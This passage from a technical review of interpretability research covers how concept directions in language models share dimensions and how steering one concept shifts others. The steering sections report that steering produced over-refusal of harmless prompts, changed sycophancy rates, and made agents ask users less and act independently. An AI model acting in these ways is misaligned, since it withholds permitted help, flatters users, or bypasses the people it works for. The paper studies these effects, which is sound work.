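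rank(A) + rank(B) − rank(A and B stacked),

where A and B are matrices with one concept direction per row. If a family of emotions spans 10 dimensions, a family of languages spans 7, and all the directions together span 15, then the two families share 2 dimensions. With noisy directions, researchers would have to use principal angles instead. A model that processes both text and images would allow the same test for facts and image attributes.

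## Does the shared structure come from language, the network or the method?

Language, the network and the extraction method can each make concept directions share a few dimensions, so a low rank alone doesn't show which is responsible. Related words appear in similar texts, so a network trained on those texts may give them overlapping directions. The network may also have too little usable space to keep concepts apart, or the extraction method may add the same vector to every direction.

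The three explanations predict different results. If the shared structure comes from language, it should follow word statistics, appear in very simple models of the same text, and change when the text changes. If it comes from the network, it should change with the network's size or training settings even when the text stays the same, and directions for meaningless concepts should have about as low a rank as directions for real ones. If it comes from the method, changing only the prompts or the averaging should change the result.

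### Shared axes from word counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues trace the geometry of word vectors to how often pairs of words appear near each other. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), they compare the probability Pᵢⱼ that words i and j appear together with the value expected by chance, PᵢPⱼ:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

Earlier work had shown that word2vec approximately finds the eigenvectors of this matrix with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives one coordinate of every word vector.

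Here is an invented matrix for two winter words and two summer words:

| | snow | ski | beach | swim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| ski | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| beach | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| swim | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

An entry of 0.6 means that two words appear together nearly twice as often as chance, and −0.4 means two-thirds as often. The largest eigenvalue, 2.4, belongs to the axis that separates winter from summer. The others are 0.8 for an axis that all four words share, and 0.4 for each of the axes that separate snow from ski and beach from swim. The directions "snow minus beach" and "ski minus swim" have no word in common, but their cosine is 0.71 because 86 per cent of each one's squared length lies on the seasonal axis. If the model can represent only the two axes with the largest eigenvalues, the directions become identical.

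Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months appear together in text depends mainly on the time between them. The eigenvectors of the resulting co-occurrence matrix are waves, and the first pair arranges the months in a circle. Later pairs have higher frequencies, and their variance falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so the theory predicts a few strong axes followed by a long tail of weaker ones. It also predicts an open curve for historical years and a rough map for American states. These shapes matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models.

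Their most informative test removed every entry that paired two months from a Wikipedia co-occurrence matrix of 25,000 words. The resulting 1,000-dimensional vectors still arranged the months in order around a circle (the analysis left out "May"). Many other words are seasonal. For example, "December" appears with "ski" more often than "August" does. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not. Removing sentences that mention two related concepts is therefore a poor test of whether their geometry comes from language, because other words carry the same information.

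*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* applies the same approach to categories. It assumes that M depends only on the distance between two words in the WordNet hierarchy. Under this assumption, if every branch of the tree splits in two, swapping the two sides of a split leaves M unchanged. The eigenvectors can therefore be chosen so that each one either has equal entries for all words at the same level or has opposite signs on the two sides of one split. The paper proves that splits nearer the root have larger leading eigenvalues, so broad distinctions appear before finer ones when the eigenvectors are ordered by eigenvalue.

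For a tree of seven words (organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish), the paper fits the curve 1.967·exp(−1.235 × distance). This curve gives eigenvalues of about 3.5 for the axis all the words share, 2.7 for the axis separating plants from animals, and 1.8 each for the axes separating flower from tree and bird from fish. The first two axes hold only 45 per cent of the total, so even an ideal hierarchy has shared axes but not a low rank.

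The researchers then sampled trees of 15 words and compared the leading eigenvectors of real word vectors with the predicted ones. Both word2vec and the output vectors of Gemma 2B matched the predictions much better than they did after the researchers shuffled the words. Park and colleagues had reported that a category is nearly orthogonal to the step to its subcategory, and the fitted curve alone reproduced this. These results are good evidence that the pattern doesn't require a special mechanism for hierarchies. However, the study excluded ambiguous words and tested output vectors, which don't depend on context. It also didn't retrain Gemma on altered text, so its evidence that word counts cause the pattern in a large model is indirect.

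### Why next-token training produces directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* looks at the training objective. In its simplified model of language, a context settles some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. Suppose the odds of male against female are the same in every context that leaves gender open. Then "king minus queen" and "man minus woman" have the same inner product with each of those contexts, so the two differences are parallel within the space those contexts span.

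When the context does determine gender, the network has to push the probability of the wrong word towards zero. This amounts to training a classifier on two separable groups. Gradient descent, the standard training method, tends towards the solution with the widest margin between the groups, which pushes all the gender differences towards the same direction. The proof covers only a simplified part of training. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97.

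When concepts depend on each other, the argument from odds only shows that the differences lie in a low-dimensional subspace. In the simulations, however, concepts usually had nearly orthogonal directions whether or not they were related, provided the network had enough dimensions. This seems to conflict with the account based on word counts, in which related concepts overlap, but the simulated concepts were only loosely related, since each one's probability, given the concepts that influenced it, was between 0.3 and 0.7. The networks in the main simulations also had as many dimensions as concepts, so there was little need for concepts to share dimensions.

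### The same text in networks of different sizes

The best evidence for how language and the network interact comes from Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of Wikipedia, and trained small networks to compress each passage's list into a few hundred dimensions and rebuild it. They kept the text the same and varied the number of dimensions and the weight decay, a training penalty on large weights.

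With 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay. Two-dimensional plots like the ones used here can exaggerate clusters, but inner products between the word vectors show a similar effect. As the number of dimensions grew, the vectors for the months became nearly orthogonal, while those for Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern. In both cases the correlations came from the text, and the network's capacity determined whether each group still shared dimensions.

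Weight decay should favour shared axes because they need less squared weight. Storing each word separately and filtering out interference takes about one unit of squared weight per word, or 10,000 in total, while projecting all the words onto 200 shared axes takes only 200. The shared axes can also help the network reconstruct a word, because other words in the passage provide evidence for it. For 81 per cent of the test passages that contained "Beatles", the network reconstructed that word better from the whole passage than from the word alone.

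This helps explain which concepts overlap, which the standard account of superposition doesn't. But these networks only rebuild lists of words. A language model also has to predict and compute, and Prieto and colleagues show that computation can create low-dimensional structure without correlated inputs. They trained a network to give the compass direction from one American city to another, using each pair of cities only once so that no two cities were correlated. Linear probes still recovered the coordinates of held-out cities from its vectors, with an R² of 0.98. When the researchers kept only the coordinate directions and replaced the other dimensions (more than 90 per cent of the total) with their means, accuracy fell only from 97.9 to 93.2 per cent. Removing the coordinate directions instead reduced it to 22.4 per cent. The two dimensions come from the task, which depends on latitude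 and longitude, not from how often the cities appear together.

### How much of the activation space is in use?

If every activation at a layer lies in a 50-dimensional subspace, so do all averages of activations and all differences between those averages. A thousand concept directions computed from such differences would then span at most 50 dimensions, whatever the concepts were.

Real activations vary at least a little along every axis, but a similar limit applies. Suppose activations have standard deviation s along some axis, and a fraction p of the examples have the concept. The difference of means along that axis can't exceed s/√(p(1 − p)), or 2s when half the examples have the concept, because the gap between the two means contributes to the total variance. Axes with little variance can therefore add only a little to the difference of means, but they can still largely determine its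 direction if the two means are nearly equal along the other axes.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how many dimensions different parts of a transformer use, using the entropy rank with unsquared singular values. They collected 10 million activations of each kind from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The combined output of the attention heads had an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the full 4,096, compared with about 90 per cent for the residual stream and the outputs of the MLP layers (the transformer's other main component). Keeping the top 39.1 per cent of the attention output's axes recovered 99 per cent of the prediction quality lost by removing that output. The residual stream needed 96.9 per cent of its axes for the same recovery. Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and GPT-2 showed a similar gap.

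Attention outputs occupy only about 60 per cent of their 4,096 dimensions, partly because the matrix that writes the heads' combined output into the residual stream shrinks some directions almost to nothing. But that is still about 2,460 dimensions, and researchers usually extract concept directions from the residual stream, which occupies more. Attention outputs therefore can't explain why a few axes describe most of the variation among hundreds of emotions or personas. However, the participation ratio, another measure of dimensionality, could be far lower for the same activations.

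The finding matters more for sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries often include "dead" features that never activate. Wang and colleagues found more dead features where activations had a lower effective dimension. They argue that random starting vectors don't match the part of the space that the activations use. Starting the vectors inside that part and using a different training algorithm reduced dead features from 87 per cent to below 1 per cent in an autoencoder with a million features.

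Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, identify another cause: some activation dimensions have a large value that hardly changes between inputs, which makes the mean activation μ large. A feature's initial reading is its inner product with μ plus a part that varies with the input. If the inner product is very negative, the feature never activates. They define γ as the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. Their formula predicts that a fraction Φ(−4.26/γ) of features will have negative readings on all of 100,000 inputs, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This fraction is about one in 100,000 when γ is 1, and 39 per cent when γ is 15, roughly its value in the protein model AlphaFold3.

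In AlphaFold3, subtracting the mean reduced the share of features dead at the start of training from 98 per cent to under 5 per cent. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89 with two kinds of feature death. A few layers still had dead features after mean subtraction because their variance was concentrated in a few directions, and whitening fixed these layers. Many dead features can therefore indicate a low effective dimension, a large mean, or both.

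### Do concepts lie on high-variance or low-variance axes?

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, found that concept directions leaned towards axes with low activation variance. This suggests that the directions don't simply inherit the network's dominant axes, which would then account for most of their length. They examined the 27 concepts from Park and colleagues' study in 17 models, using final-layer activations for isolated words. They ordered the axes from most to least variance and counted how many it took to cover half of each direction's squared length. For concept directions, those axes held 93 per cent of the activation variance on average, compared with 76 per cent for random directions.

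This happened in 14 of the 17 models. The two Llama 3.2 models showed almost no difference from random directions, and OLMoE showed the opposite. The paper emphasises another score that is negative in all 17 models, but random directions can also have negative scores, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Subtracting two similar words could also create the pattern by cancelling their shared high-variance part. However, Acharya and colleagues found a similar pattern with sparse autoencoders and linear probes in several Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

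The main limitation is that the axes come from the model's output vectors, not its activations. Activations could vary a lot along an axis where the output vectors barely differ. The result therefore suggests that concept directions don't follow the main axes of the output vectors, but they may still follow those of the activations. Differences between output vectors showed the reverse pattern in the four models tested, leaning towards high-variance axes, so the choice of vectors can reverse the answer even within a single model.

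### How the method can add a shared vector

Suppose the true directions u₁ to uₘ are orthogonal and have length 1, so the concepts have nothing in common. Suppose also that the extraction method adds the same vector c to each direction, where c has length a and is orthogonal to all of them. The measured directions are then vᵢ = uᵢ + c.

Each vᵢ has squared length 1 + a², and the inner product of any two is a², so their cosine is a²/(1 + a²). The table of inner products has one eigenvalue of 1 + ma², while the other m − 1 are all 1. This gives

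participation ratio = m²(1 + a²)² / ((1 + ma²)² + m − 1).

For 100 concepts:

| Length of c | Cosine between directions | Share of first axis | Participation ratio | After centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0% | 100 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 20.8% | 20 | 99 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50.5% | 3.9 | 99 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 80.2% | 1.6 | 99 |

When the shared vector c is as long as the true directions, 100 unrelated concepts appear to have about four dimensions. Centring the directions would reveal the problem, but testing new concepts wouldn't, because the first axis would also capture about half of any new direction with the same c.

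Sampling noise in a shared baseline can produce a vector like this by itself. Suppose the concept labels are meaningless, a researcher subtracts the same neutral average from every concept's average, and every group, including the neutral one, has the same number of examples. Each direction is then one group's noise minus the neutral group's noise. In a high-dimensional space, these noise vectors are nearly orthogonal and about equally long, as in the third row of the table. A much larger neutral group reduces the shared noise.

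If the prompts for all the concepts contain wording that the neutral prompts lack, that wording affects every direction. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) provides evidence of how large this effect can be. Hu, Niu and Varma placed about 1,000 words in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and in five others that asked about qualities such as feelings or sensory properties. They then measured how each word's representation moved from the neutral prompt to each of the others. Their figures imply that changing the prompt moved most words in a similar direction, with a typical displacement only 38 to 50 degrees from the average displacement, compared with about 90 degrees for random directions.

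Leaving the overall mean in the vectors can have an even stronger effect. Suppose γ is 15 and each concept's average lies as far from the overall mean as a typical activation does. If the concept shifts are orthogonal to each other and to the mean, the averages for two unrelated concepts will have a cosine of 0.996. An ordinary difference of means avoids this because the nearly constant dimensions cancel. Those dimensions can still affect the result if their values depend on formatting or position and the two sets of prompts differ in those ways.

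A shared component can reflect a real difference between emotional and neutral texts that many emotions have in common. If so, it should persist when researchers change the template and the neutral texts. Sofroniew et al. and Lu et al. centred their vectors, so a component common to every emotion or every role can't explain their results, but a component shared by only some of the vectors would remain after centring.

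### Directions that change with context

Using one template for everything removes the difference in wording, but the resulting directions may apply only to that template. In the study by Hu and colleagues, the first principal component of the displacements explained only 7 to 15 per cent of the variance. PCA normally subtracts the average displacement first, so this low figure shows that words moved in many different ways beyond their common shift. It doesn't contradict the similar directions above.

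Some of this variation was systematic. Abstract words deviated more from the average direction than concrete words. The correlation between concreteness and deviation ranged from −0.21 to −0.41 in the four models reported in detail. Words with many close neighbours in word2vec tended to move less. These correlations are moderate, so most of the variation remains unexplained.

Subtracting one word's vector from another's cancels only the shifts that both words share. For example, suppose the difference between two words' vectors is (1, 0) in the neutral prompt, and another prompt shifts the first word's vector by (−0.2, 0.6) more than the second word's. The difference becomes (0.8, 0.6), which is 37 degrees from the original direction. The cosines and effective dimension of a whole set of directions can change in the same way, so a single matrix of directions may not capture a concept's role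 in other contexts.

The displacements were also similar across models. Hu and colleagues used similarities between words' displacements in one model to predict the displacements of held-out words in another better than chance. This is evidence against explanations specific to one network, but the models are all transformers trained on large amounts of text, so the result can't separate the effects of language and architecture. They also report that co-occurrence statistics don't fully explain the similarity between models' concept representations, and that this similarity collapses when the context is scrambled. Co-occurrence statistics may therefore explain the broad arrangement of words better than they explain how words are used in a sentence. Similarly, Karkada and colleagues found that when the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the representations of months became more circular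 as they passed through the layers.

### Comparisons that separate the explanations

Testing each explanation requires a comparison that changes one factor and holds the others fixed. Researchers have made several such comparisons, mostly in simple models or for single words.

| What changes | What stays fixed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Word statistics | Method of making word vectors | Karkada and colleagues removed month pairs, and the circle survived |
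| Number of dimensions, weight decay | Text | Prieto and colleagues found more sharing in smaller or penalised networks |
| Real or random directions | Network and axes | Acharya and colleagues found a difference in most models, but on output-vector axes |
| Prompt template | Network and words | Hu and colleagues found a common shift and large differences between words |

No experiment has yet combined these comparisons for emotions and personas. Researchers could train language models of several sizes on the same text, both in its original form and altered so that, for example, pleasant and unpleasant words appear in the same contexts. They could then extract centred directions with at least two templates and compare them with random directions that have the same covariance as the activations. If a valence axis disappeared only when the text changed, language would be the main cause. If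 it weakened steadily as networks trained on the original text got larger, limited capacity would partly explain it. If it depended on the template, the method would partly explain it.

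## Does steering one concept move the others?

Steering one concept often moves others. For linear readings taken at the layer where the vector is added, the size of the movement follows from the geometry. Let vᵢ and vⱼ be two concept directions of length 1. Adding α units of vᵢ to the activation h changes the reading on vⱼ to

vⱼ·(h + αvᵢ) = vⱼ·h + α cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the directions. If their cosine is 0.3, pushing one concept by ten units moves the reading on the other by three. If the cosine is zero, the other reading stays where it was.

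This rule is arithmetic, so it holds in any network. Experiments need to test whether the model's output also follows it after the later layers process the change.

### Moving one reading and holding the rest still

Suppose we want to raise the reading on direction i by 1 and leave the readings on all the others unchanged. Let V be the matrix whose rows are the m directions, and let G = VVᵀ be the matrix of their inner products. Then the change x to the activation must satisfy Vx = eᵢ, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere.

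Any part of x outside the span of the directions adds length without affecting a reading, so the shortest solution is a combination of the directions, x = Vᵀa. Substituting this gives Ga = eᵢ. If G has an inverse, a = G⁻¹eᵢ, and the squared length of the change is

‖x‖² = aᵀGa = (G⁻¹)ᵢᵢ.

The length is therefore the square root of the matching diagonal entry of G⁻¹. For two directions with cosine c, that entry is 1/(1 − c²).

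| Cosine between the two directions | Length of the smallest isolated change |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 |
| 0.95 | 3.20 |
| 1 | no solution |

For example, take v1 = (1, 0) and v2 = (0.8, 0.6), which have a cosine of 0.8. The smallest change that raises the reading on v1 by 1 without changing the reading on v2 is (1, −1.33). Its first coordinate adds 1 to the reading on v1 and 0.8 to the reading on v2. Its second coordinate subtracts 0.8 from the reading on v2 and doesn't affect the reading on v1.

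If one direction is an exact linear combination of the others, their readings determine its reading, so steering cannot change that reading alone. For example, the 28 directions between eight languages span only seven dimensions, so any steering vector that changes one of the 28 readings also changes at least one other.

A low effective dimension doesn't always make isolated steering difficult. Adding an equally long shared vector to each of 100 unrelated directions gave a participation ratio of only 3.9, but an isolated change there has length 1.41, because half of each direction's squared length belongs to that direction alone. If 100 directions of length 1 are instead spread evenly over ten dimensions, apart from a separate remainder of length 0.1 for each, the participation ratio is higher, at about 10, but an isolated change is typically about 9.5 long. That change consists mostly of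 the small remainders, which in practice might be estimation noise. Any isolated change also keeps only the listed concepts fixed, so it could still move others that nobody measured.

### Twenty-eight scales in the embedding matrix

Kozlowski and colleagues tested the cosine rule on the directions for their 28 semantic scales, such as kind–cruel. They shifted a word's vector in the embedding matrix along one scale by 0.35 of the vector's length, then rescaled it to its original length. For each of the other scales, they then prompted the model to choose which of two opposites was more associated with the word. They averaged the answers over ten pairs of opposites per scale and over both orders of each pair. In their example, moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also makes the model more likely to associate it with kindness.

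If a word's vector starts at right angles to both scales, this shift turns it by about 19 degrees. Its cosine with the steered scale rises from 0 to 0.33. If the two scales have a cosine of 0.3 with each other, its cosine with the other scale rises from 0 to about 0.10.

In all three Gemma 3 models, the side effects grew roughly in line with the cosine between the two scales (p < 0.001). They were largest in the smallest model, where the most closely aligned pairs moved by an average of 10 percentage points. The p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the pairs all draw on the same 28 directions and so are not independent. Still, the effect had to pass through the whole network to reach the answer, so the overlap in the embedding matrix affects how the model uses words.

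The test was also an easy one for the cosine rule, because Kozlowski and colleagues changed one word's input vector and then asked about that word's meaning, using the same kinds of antonyms that had defined the directions. Steering, by contrast, usually changes the activations of every token in the middle of the network, and researchers then judge whole responses.

### Valence, arousal, refusal and sycophancy

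Sun and colleagues steered Llama 3.1-8B along their valence and arousal axes at every layer and token. They had made the axes orthogonal, so by the cosine rule, steering along one should not change the reading on the other. Arousal steering mostly fit this prediction, changing the text's intensity but leaving its positive or negative tone almost unchanged. But steering valence in either direction raised arousal. On a scale from 1 to 5, the increase was 0.49 at the strongest positive valence and 0.22 at the strongest negative valence.

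A linear side effect would reverse when the steering vector is reversed, so no cosine similarity between the concept directions can explain this result. The result does fit the V-shaped arrangement of emotions that Choi and Weber found.

Steering along the same axes also affected behaviour that was not used to find them. Refusals increased almost monotonically as arousal was lowered. On XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look dangerous, the refusal rate rose from 8 to 86 per cent at the strongest calm setting, while steering along random directions kept it within 2 to 3 percentage points of the baseline. However, arousal steering at maximum strength also made 29 to 71 per cent of the output abnormal, so the 86 per cent figure is weak evidence of how a working model would behave. Qwen3-14B provides cleaner evidence. Its refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 89.5 to 95.5 per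 cent, with less than 1 per cent of its output abnormal.

Sun and colleagues measured sycophancy as the share of multiple-choice answers that matched an opinion the user had stated. On politics questions, steering towards lower arousal reduced it from 78 to 61 per cent, and steering towards higher arousal raised it to 84 per cent. On philosophy questions, it varied only between 65 and 71 per cent. Steering valence had less consistent effects. On a survey about language technology, steering it in either direction reduced sycophancy, from 97 per cent to 91 or 85. General disruption might explain both decreases, because a baseline of 97 per cent leaves almost no room for an increase.

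They attribute the effect on refusal to individual words. "I can't" appeared in 77 per cent of Llama's refusals and in none of its compliant answers, and the output vectors of typical refusal words are lower in valence and arousal than those of words like "Here". Moving the state towards low arousal therefore directly raises the scores of refusal words. This is plausible for refusal but hardly applies to sycophancy, since the answers to multiple-choice questions don't begin with such words.

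### Sixty-seven behaviours and their side effects

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested the cosine rule on a much wider range of behaviour. They built difference-of-means directions for 67 behaviours, such as concision and thoroughness, in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, between 47 and 52 directions reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. The researchers steered with each of these at five strengths on 96 prompts, and another model scored every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. They then made a table of effects with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Each entry is the slope of the measured behaviour's score against steering strength.

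Steering a behaviour produced roughly 22 to 33 statistically significant side effects, or 33 to 50 per cent of those possible. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the scores by about 0.007 points, so disturbing the activations at random doesn't explain the side effects.

But cosine similarity explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in these effects for behaviours held out of the fit. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, so cosine has some value as a warning. The best of five alternative measures reached 23 per cent, and which one worked best depended on the model. Cosine did worse for refusal, where people would most like to rely on it. A direction's cosine with the refusal direction did not correlate positively with its measured effect on refusal, so a low cosine with that direction is not evidence that a steering vector is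 safe.

Part of the problem is that many effects are not symmetric. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent of cases. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so its sign can match only one of these effects.

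This doesn't rule out a linear account, because the vector that changes a concept need not be the vector that reads it. Suppose the steering vectors are v1 = (1, 0) and v2 = (0.6, 0.8), and the reading weights are w1 = (1, −1) and w2 = (0.5, 1). Adding v1 raises the second reading by 0.5, and adding v2 lowers the first by 0.2, although v1 and v2 have a cosine of 0.6. If a matrix J describes how a small change travels from the steered layer to the layer where we measure it, the general rule is

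change in reading j = α wⱼᵀ J vᵢ.

The cosine rule is the special case in which J is the identity matrix and each concept uses the same vector for steering and reading.

Ong and colleagues base their forecasts on this more general form. They learn the map between layers and the reading weights from ordinary, unsteered text. Their forecasts correctly predicted whether a major side effect would be an increase or a decrease in 68 to 78 per cent of the cases they flagged, a useful improvement over cosine. The size of an effect depended mainly on which behaviour they measured rather than which one they steered.

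### Five traits and one change in behaviour

Nearly orthogonal vectors can also have very similar effects. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) studied five traits of AI agents in a Qwen model. For each trait, Yap trained a linear probe on a sparse autoencoder's features, then used the autoencoder's dictionary to convert the probe's weights into a steering vector. The largest cosine between any two of the five vectors was 0.086.

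The model then worked through 50 scenarios with tools for running code, searching the web, handling files and asking the user. Without steering, 78 per cent of its tool calls were questions to the user. The table shows how each vector changed the model's behaviour at one steering strength. The numbers are differences from the unsteered model, in standard deviations.

| Steered trait | Its own measure | Completing the task without asking | Number of other tool calls |
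|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Eagerness to use tools | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Persistence | −0.52 | 1.29 | 0.25 |
| Risk calibration | 0.40 | 1.29 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.52 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

Every vector made the model ask the user less, and no vector had its largest effect only on its own trait. Even the deference vector made the model less deferential. Yap concludes that the traits share one axis of agency, with deferring to the user at one end and acting independently at the other.

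The way Yap measured behavior makes this conclusion less secure than the table suggests. Yap counted a run as autonomous if the model never asked the user, so a model too disrupted to call any tool would get a perfect autonomy score. This matters most for the persistence and risk calibration vectors, which had the largest effects on asking but did not reliably increase other tool calls. This suggests that they mainly suppressed asking. The deference measure is also the exact opposite of the autonomy measure, so the two could not have changed independently.

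The cosines are also uncertain, because most of the vectors come from different layers, where the same coordinates may have different meanings. The only pair from the same layer, tool use and risk calibration, had a cosine of −0.065. This is strong evidence that the two directions are distinct, but the risk vector was one of two vectors that only suppressed asking.

The other three vectors, for autonomy, tool use and deference, are better evidence for a common effect because they all led the model to ask less and do more. What it did varied, however. At the settings Yap compared, the autonomy vector produced a nearly even mix of code and web searches, while 88 per cent of the calls under the tool-use vector were web searches. The deference vector produced a more varied mix, including some questions to the user. These results come from one model and 50 scenarios, so the shared axis needs replication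 with measures that do not overlap.

### Different reasons for refusing

Models may refuse a request because it is dangerous, too vague to answer, or beyond what they can do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal in three models, using 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma 2, cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, though a few pairs were nearly orthogonal. Directions for unsafe requests formed one cluster, and those for vague or impossible requests formed another.

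All 11 directions had almost the same effect when used to steer Gemma towards refusal. The model refused at least 92 per cent of the requests it was supposed to refuse and at least 93 per cent of the harmless ones, compared with 50 per cent of each before steering. These rates are too close to the maximum to show whether some directions are stronger than others. At lower strengths, the directions for vague and impossible requests took effect more gradually. The direction for incomplete requests was an exception in Qwen, where it left both rates at about 50 per cent.

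The directions differed more clearly in the wording of the refusals. Steering with the direction from requests that treated the model as human made it stress that it was not human, while the direction from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Directions from unsafe requests produced mentions of harm and illegality. Joad and colleagues also found a core of sparse-autoencoder features common to all the categories, and many features specific to one or a few. They cite earlier work that also found several effective directions for refusal.

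The cosine rule roughly predicts this result, unlike the agency result. If 11 directions have an average cosine of 0.5 with each other, each has a cosine of about 0.74 with their normalised sum, so steering with any of them moves the model a long way along the component they share. Some of the overlap may come from the method, because ten of the directions were computed with the same pool of harmless prompts and share whatever is peculiar to that pool.

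Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts to compare knowledge-based and safety-based refusal. Each set contains a request for information the model can't have (such as a fact about a fictional entity), a similar request for something it shouldn't provide, and an answerable version of each. Subtracting the activations for the answerable versions from those for the original requests gives a direction for each kind of refusal.

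The two directions had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models at the layer where they were most similar. Son and colleagues also split each direction into a common part, which lies along the line midway between the two, and a remainder. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the remainder 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths follow from the cosine, so they are not additional evidence of overlap.

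Probes trained to recognise safety-based refusals were 80 to 86 per cent accurate on knowledge-based ones. Probes trained on knowledge-based refusals were only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety-based ones, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Son and colleagues take this to mean that safety-based refusal depends more on the component the two share. The probes' cutoffs may instead have transferred badly, since a probe can rank the prompts correctly and still put the boundary in the wrong place.

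The two kinds of refusal differed most clearly near the output. The common direction, when translated into words at the last layer, favoured "sorry" and "regret". The difference between the directions separated words about availability, such as "presently", from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues propose that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason. The timing is less certain than the two-part structure, because they did not scale the shifts to equal length before comparing them. If activations grow through the network, a difference that existed earlier would also appear to emerge late. Steering usually increased refusals of the answerable prompts, by a lot in Llama and only a little in Gemma.

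### How later layers can merge distinct directions

For small changes, we can describe the layers between the steered activation and the output by a matrix J, as in the rule for side effects. Suppose J has a single row, (1, 1, 0), so that the output is the sum of the first two coordinates. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are orthogonal, yet adding either one to the activation raises the output by 1. Adding (0, 0, 1) leaves the output unchanged, even if a probe can accurately read a concept from that direction. Two directions have the same effect whenever J maps their difference to zero.

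In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a set of steering vectors, one per layer, in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The vectors were trained to reproduce the improvement that reinforcement learning had produced on science questions. They then trained more sets, each orthogonal to all the earlier ones. The first set gave 67.5 per cent accuracy on its own, and the eighth still gave 62.0 per cent. At every steered layer, at least eight orthogonal directions could therefore support similar performance.

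The effect of steering also seems to depend on how many layers follow the change. Cai and colleagues found that a fixed vector worked well in the early and middle layers but less well near the output, perhaps because fewer layers remained to adapt it to the context. Varying the vector's strength from token to token recovered some of the lost effectiveness.

A steering vector's success also depends on the words it promotes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) studied 24 binary concepts and reported rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.84 between the weight a direction gave to the target word in the output and the change that steering produced. Two directions can give weight to the same word even if their cosine is low, and can differ in the part that determines the next word even if their cosine is high.

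The effect of steering also depends on when the vector is added. Yap's autonomy vector had almost no effect when added only while the model generated its response, but a large effect when also added while the model processed the prompt. The vector shifts the linear reading by the same amount in both cases, so we can't predict the behaviour from that shift alone.

### Separate tests for activations and behaviour

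If the effects of steering were linear, a low-rank matrix of concept directions would always produce a low-rank table of behavioural effects, because the table would be that matrix multiplied by fixed matrices, and multiplication cannot raise the rank. A low-rank table would not imply low-rank directions, because later layers could still map many independent directions to the same effect, as they may have done with the agency vectors.

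Steering effects are not always linear, so even the guarantee can fail. Positive and negative valence steering use opposite vectors, which together span one dimension, but their effects on valence and arousal span two. Those effects were about (0.75, 0.49) for positive steering and (−0.73, 0.22) for negative steering.

Researchers therefore need to test activations and behaviour separately. For activations, they can analyse the matrix of concept directions, and for behaviour, a table of steering effects like the one Ong and colleagues made. In that table, a single pattern, ranging from short answers to elaborate ones full of explanation and initiative, explained about 64 per cent of the variance. When the researchers scored the same behaviours in unsteered text, the leading pattern explained no more than 10 per cent, so the concentration came from steering and not from the choice of behaviours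 or the judge.

They also report a participation ratio of 4.6 to 4.9 for the effects, compared with 23 to 26 after shuffling. But if one component holds 64 per cent of the variance, the usual participation ratio can be at most 1/0.64², or about 2.4, so the two figures must come from different formulas or different preparations of the table. Either way, the effects have few dimensions, though a one-dimensional model would miss roughly half of the significant side effects, which remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed the main pattern.

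The choice of measures can force a low rank. If researchers record only whether a model refuses, each of the 11 refusal directions gets a single number, so the table has rank 1 at most, whatever the model does. Scoring mentions of harm, admissions of ignorance and requests for clarification separately could reveal the differences that Joad and colleagues saw in the wording.

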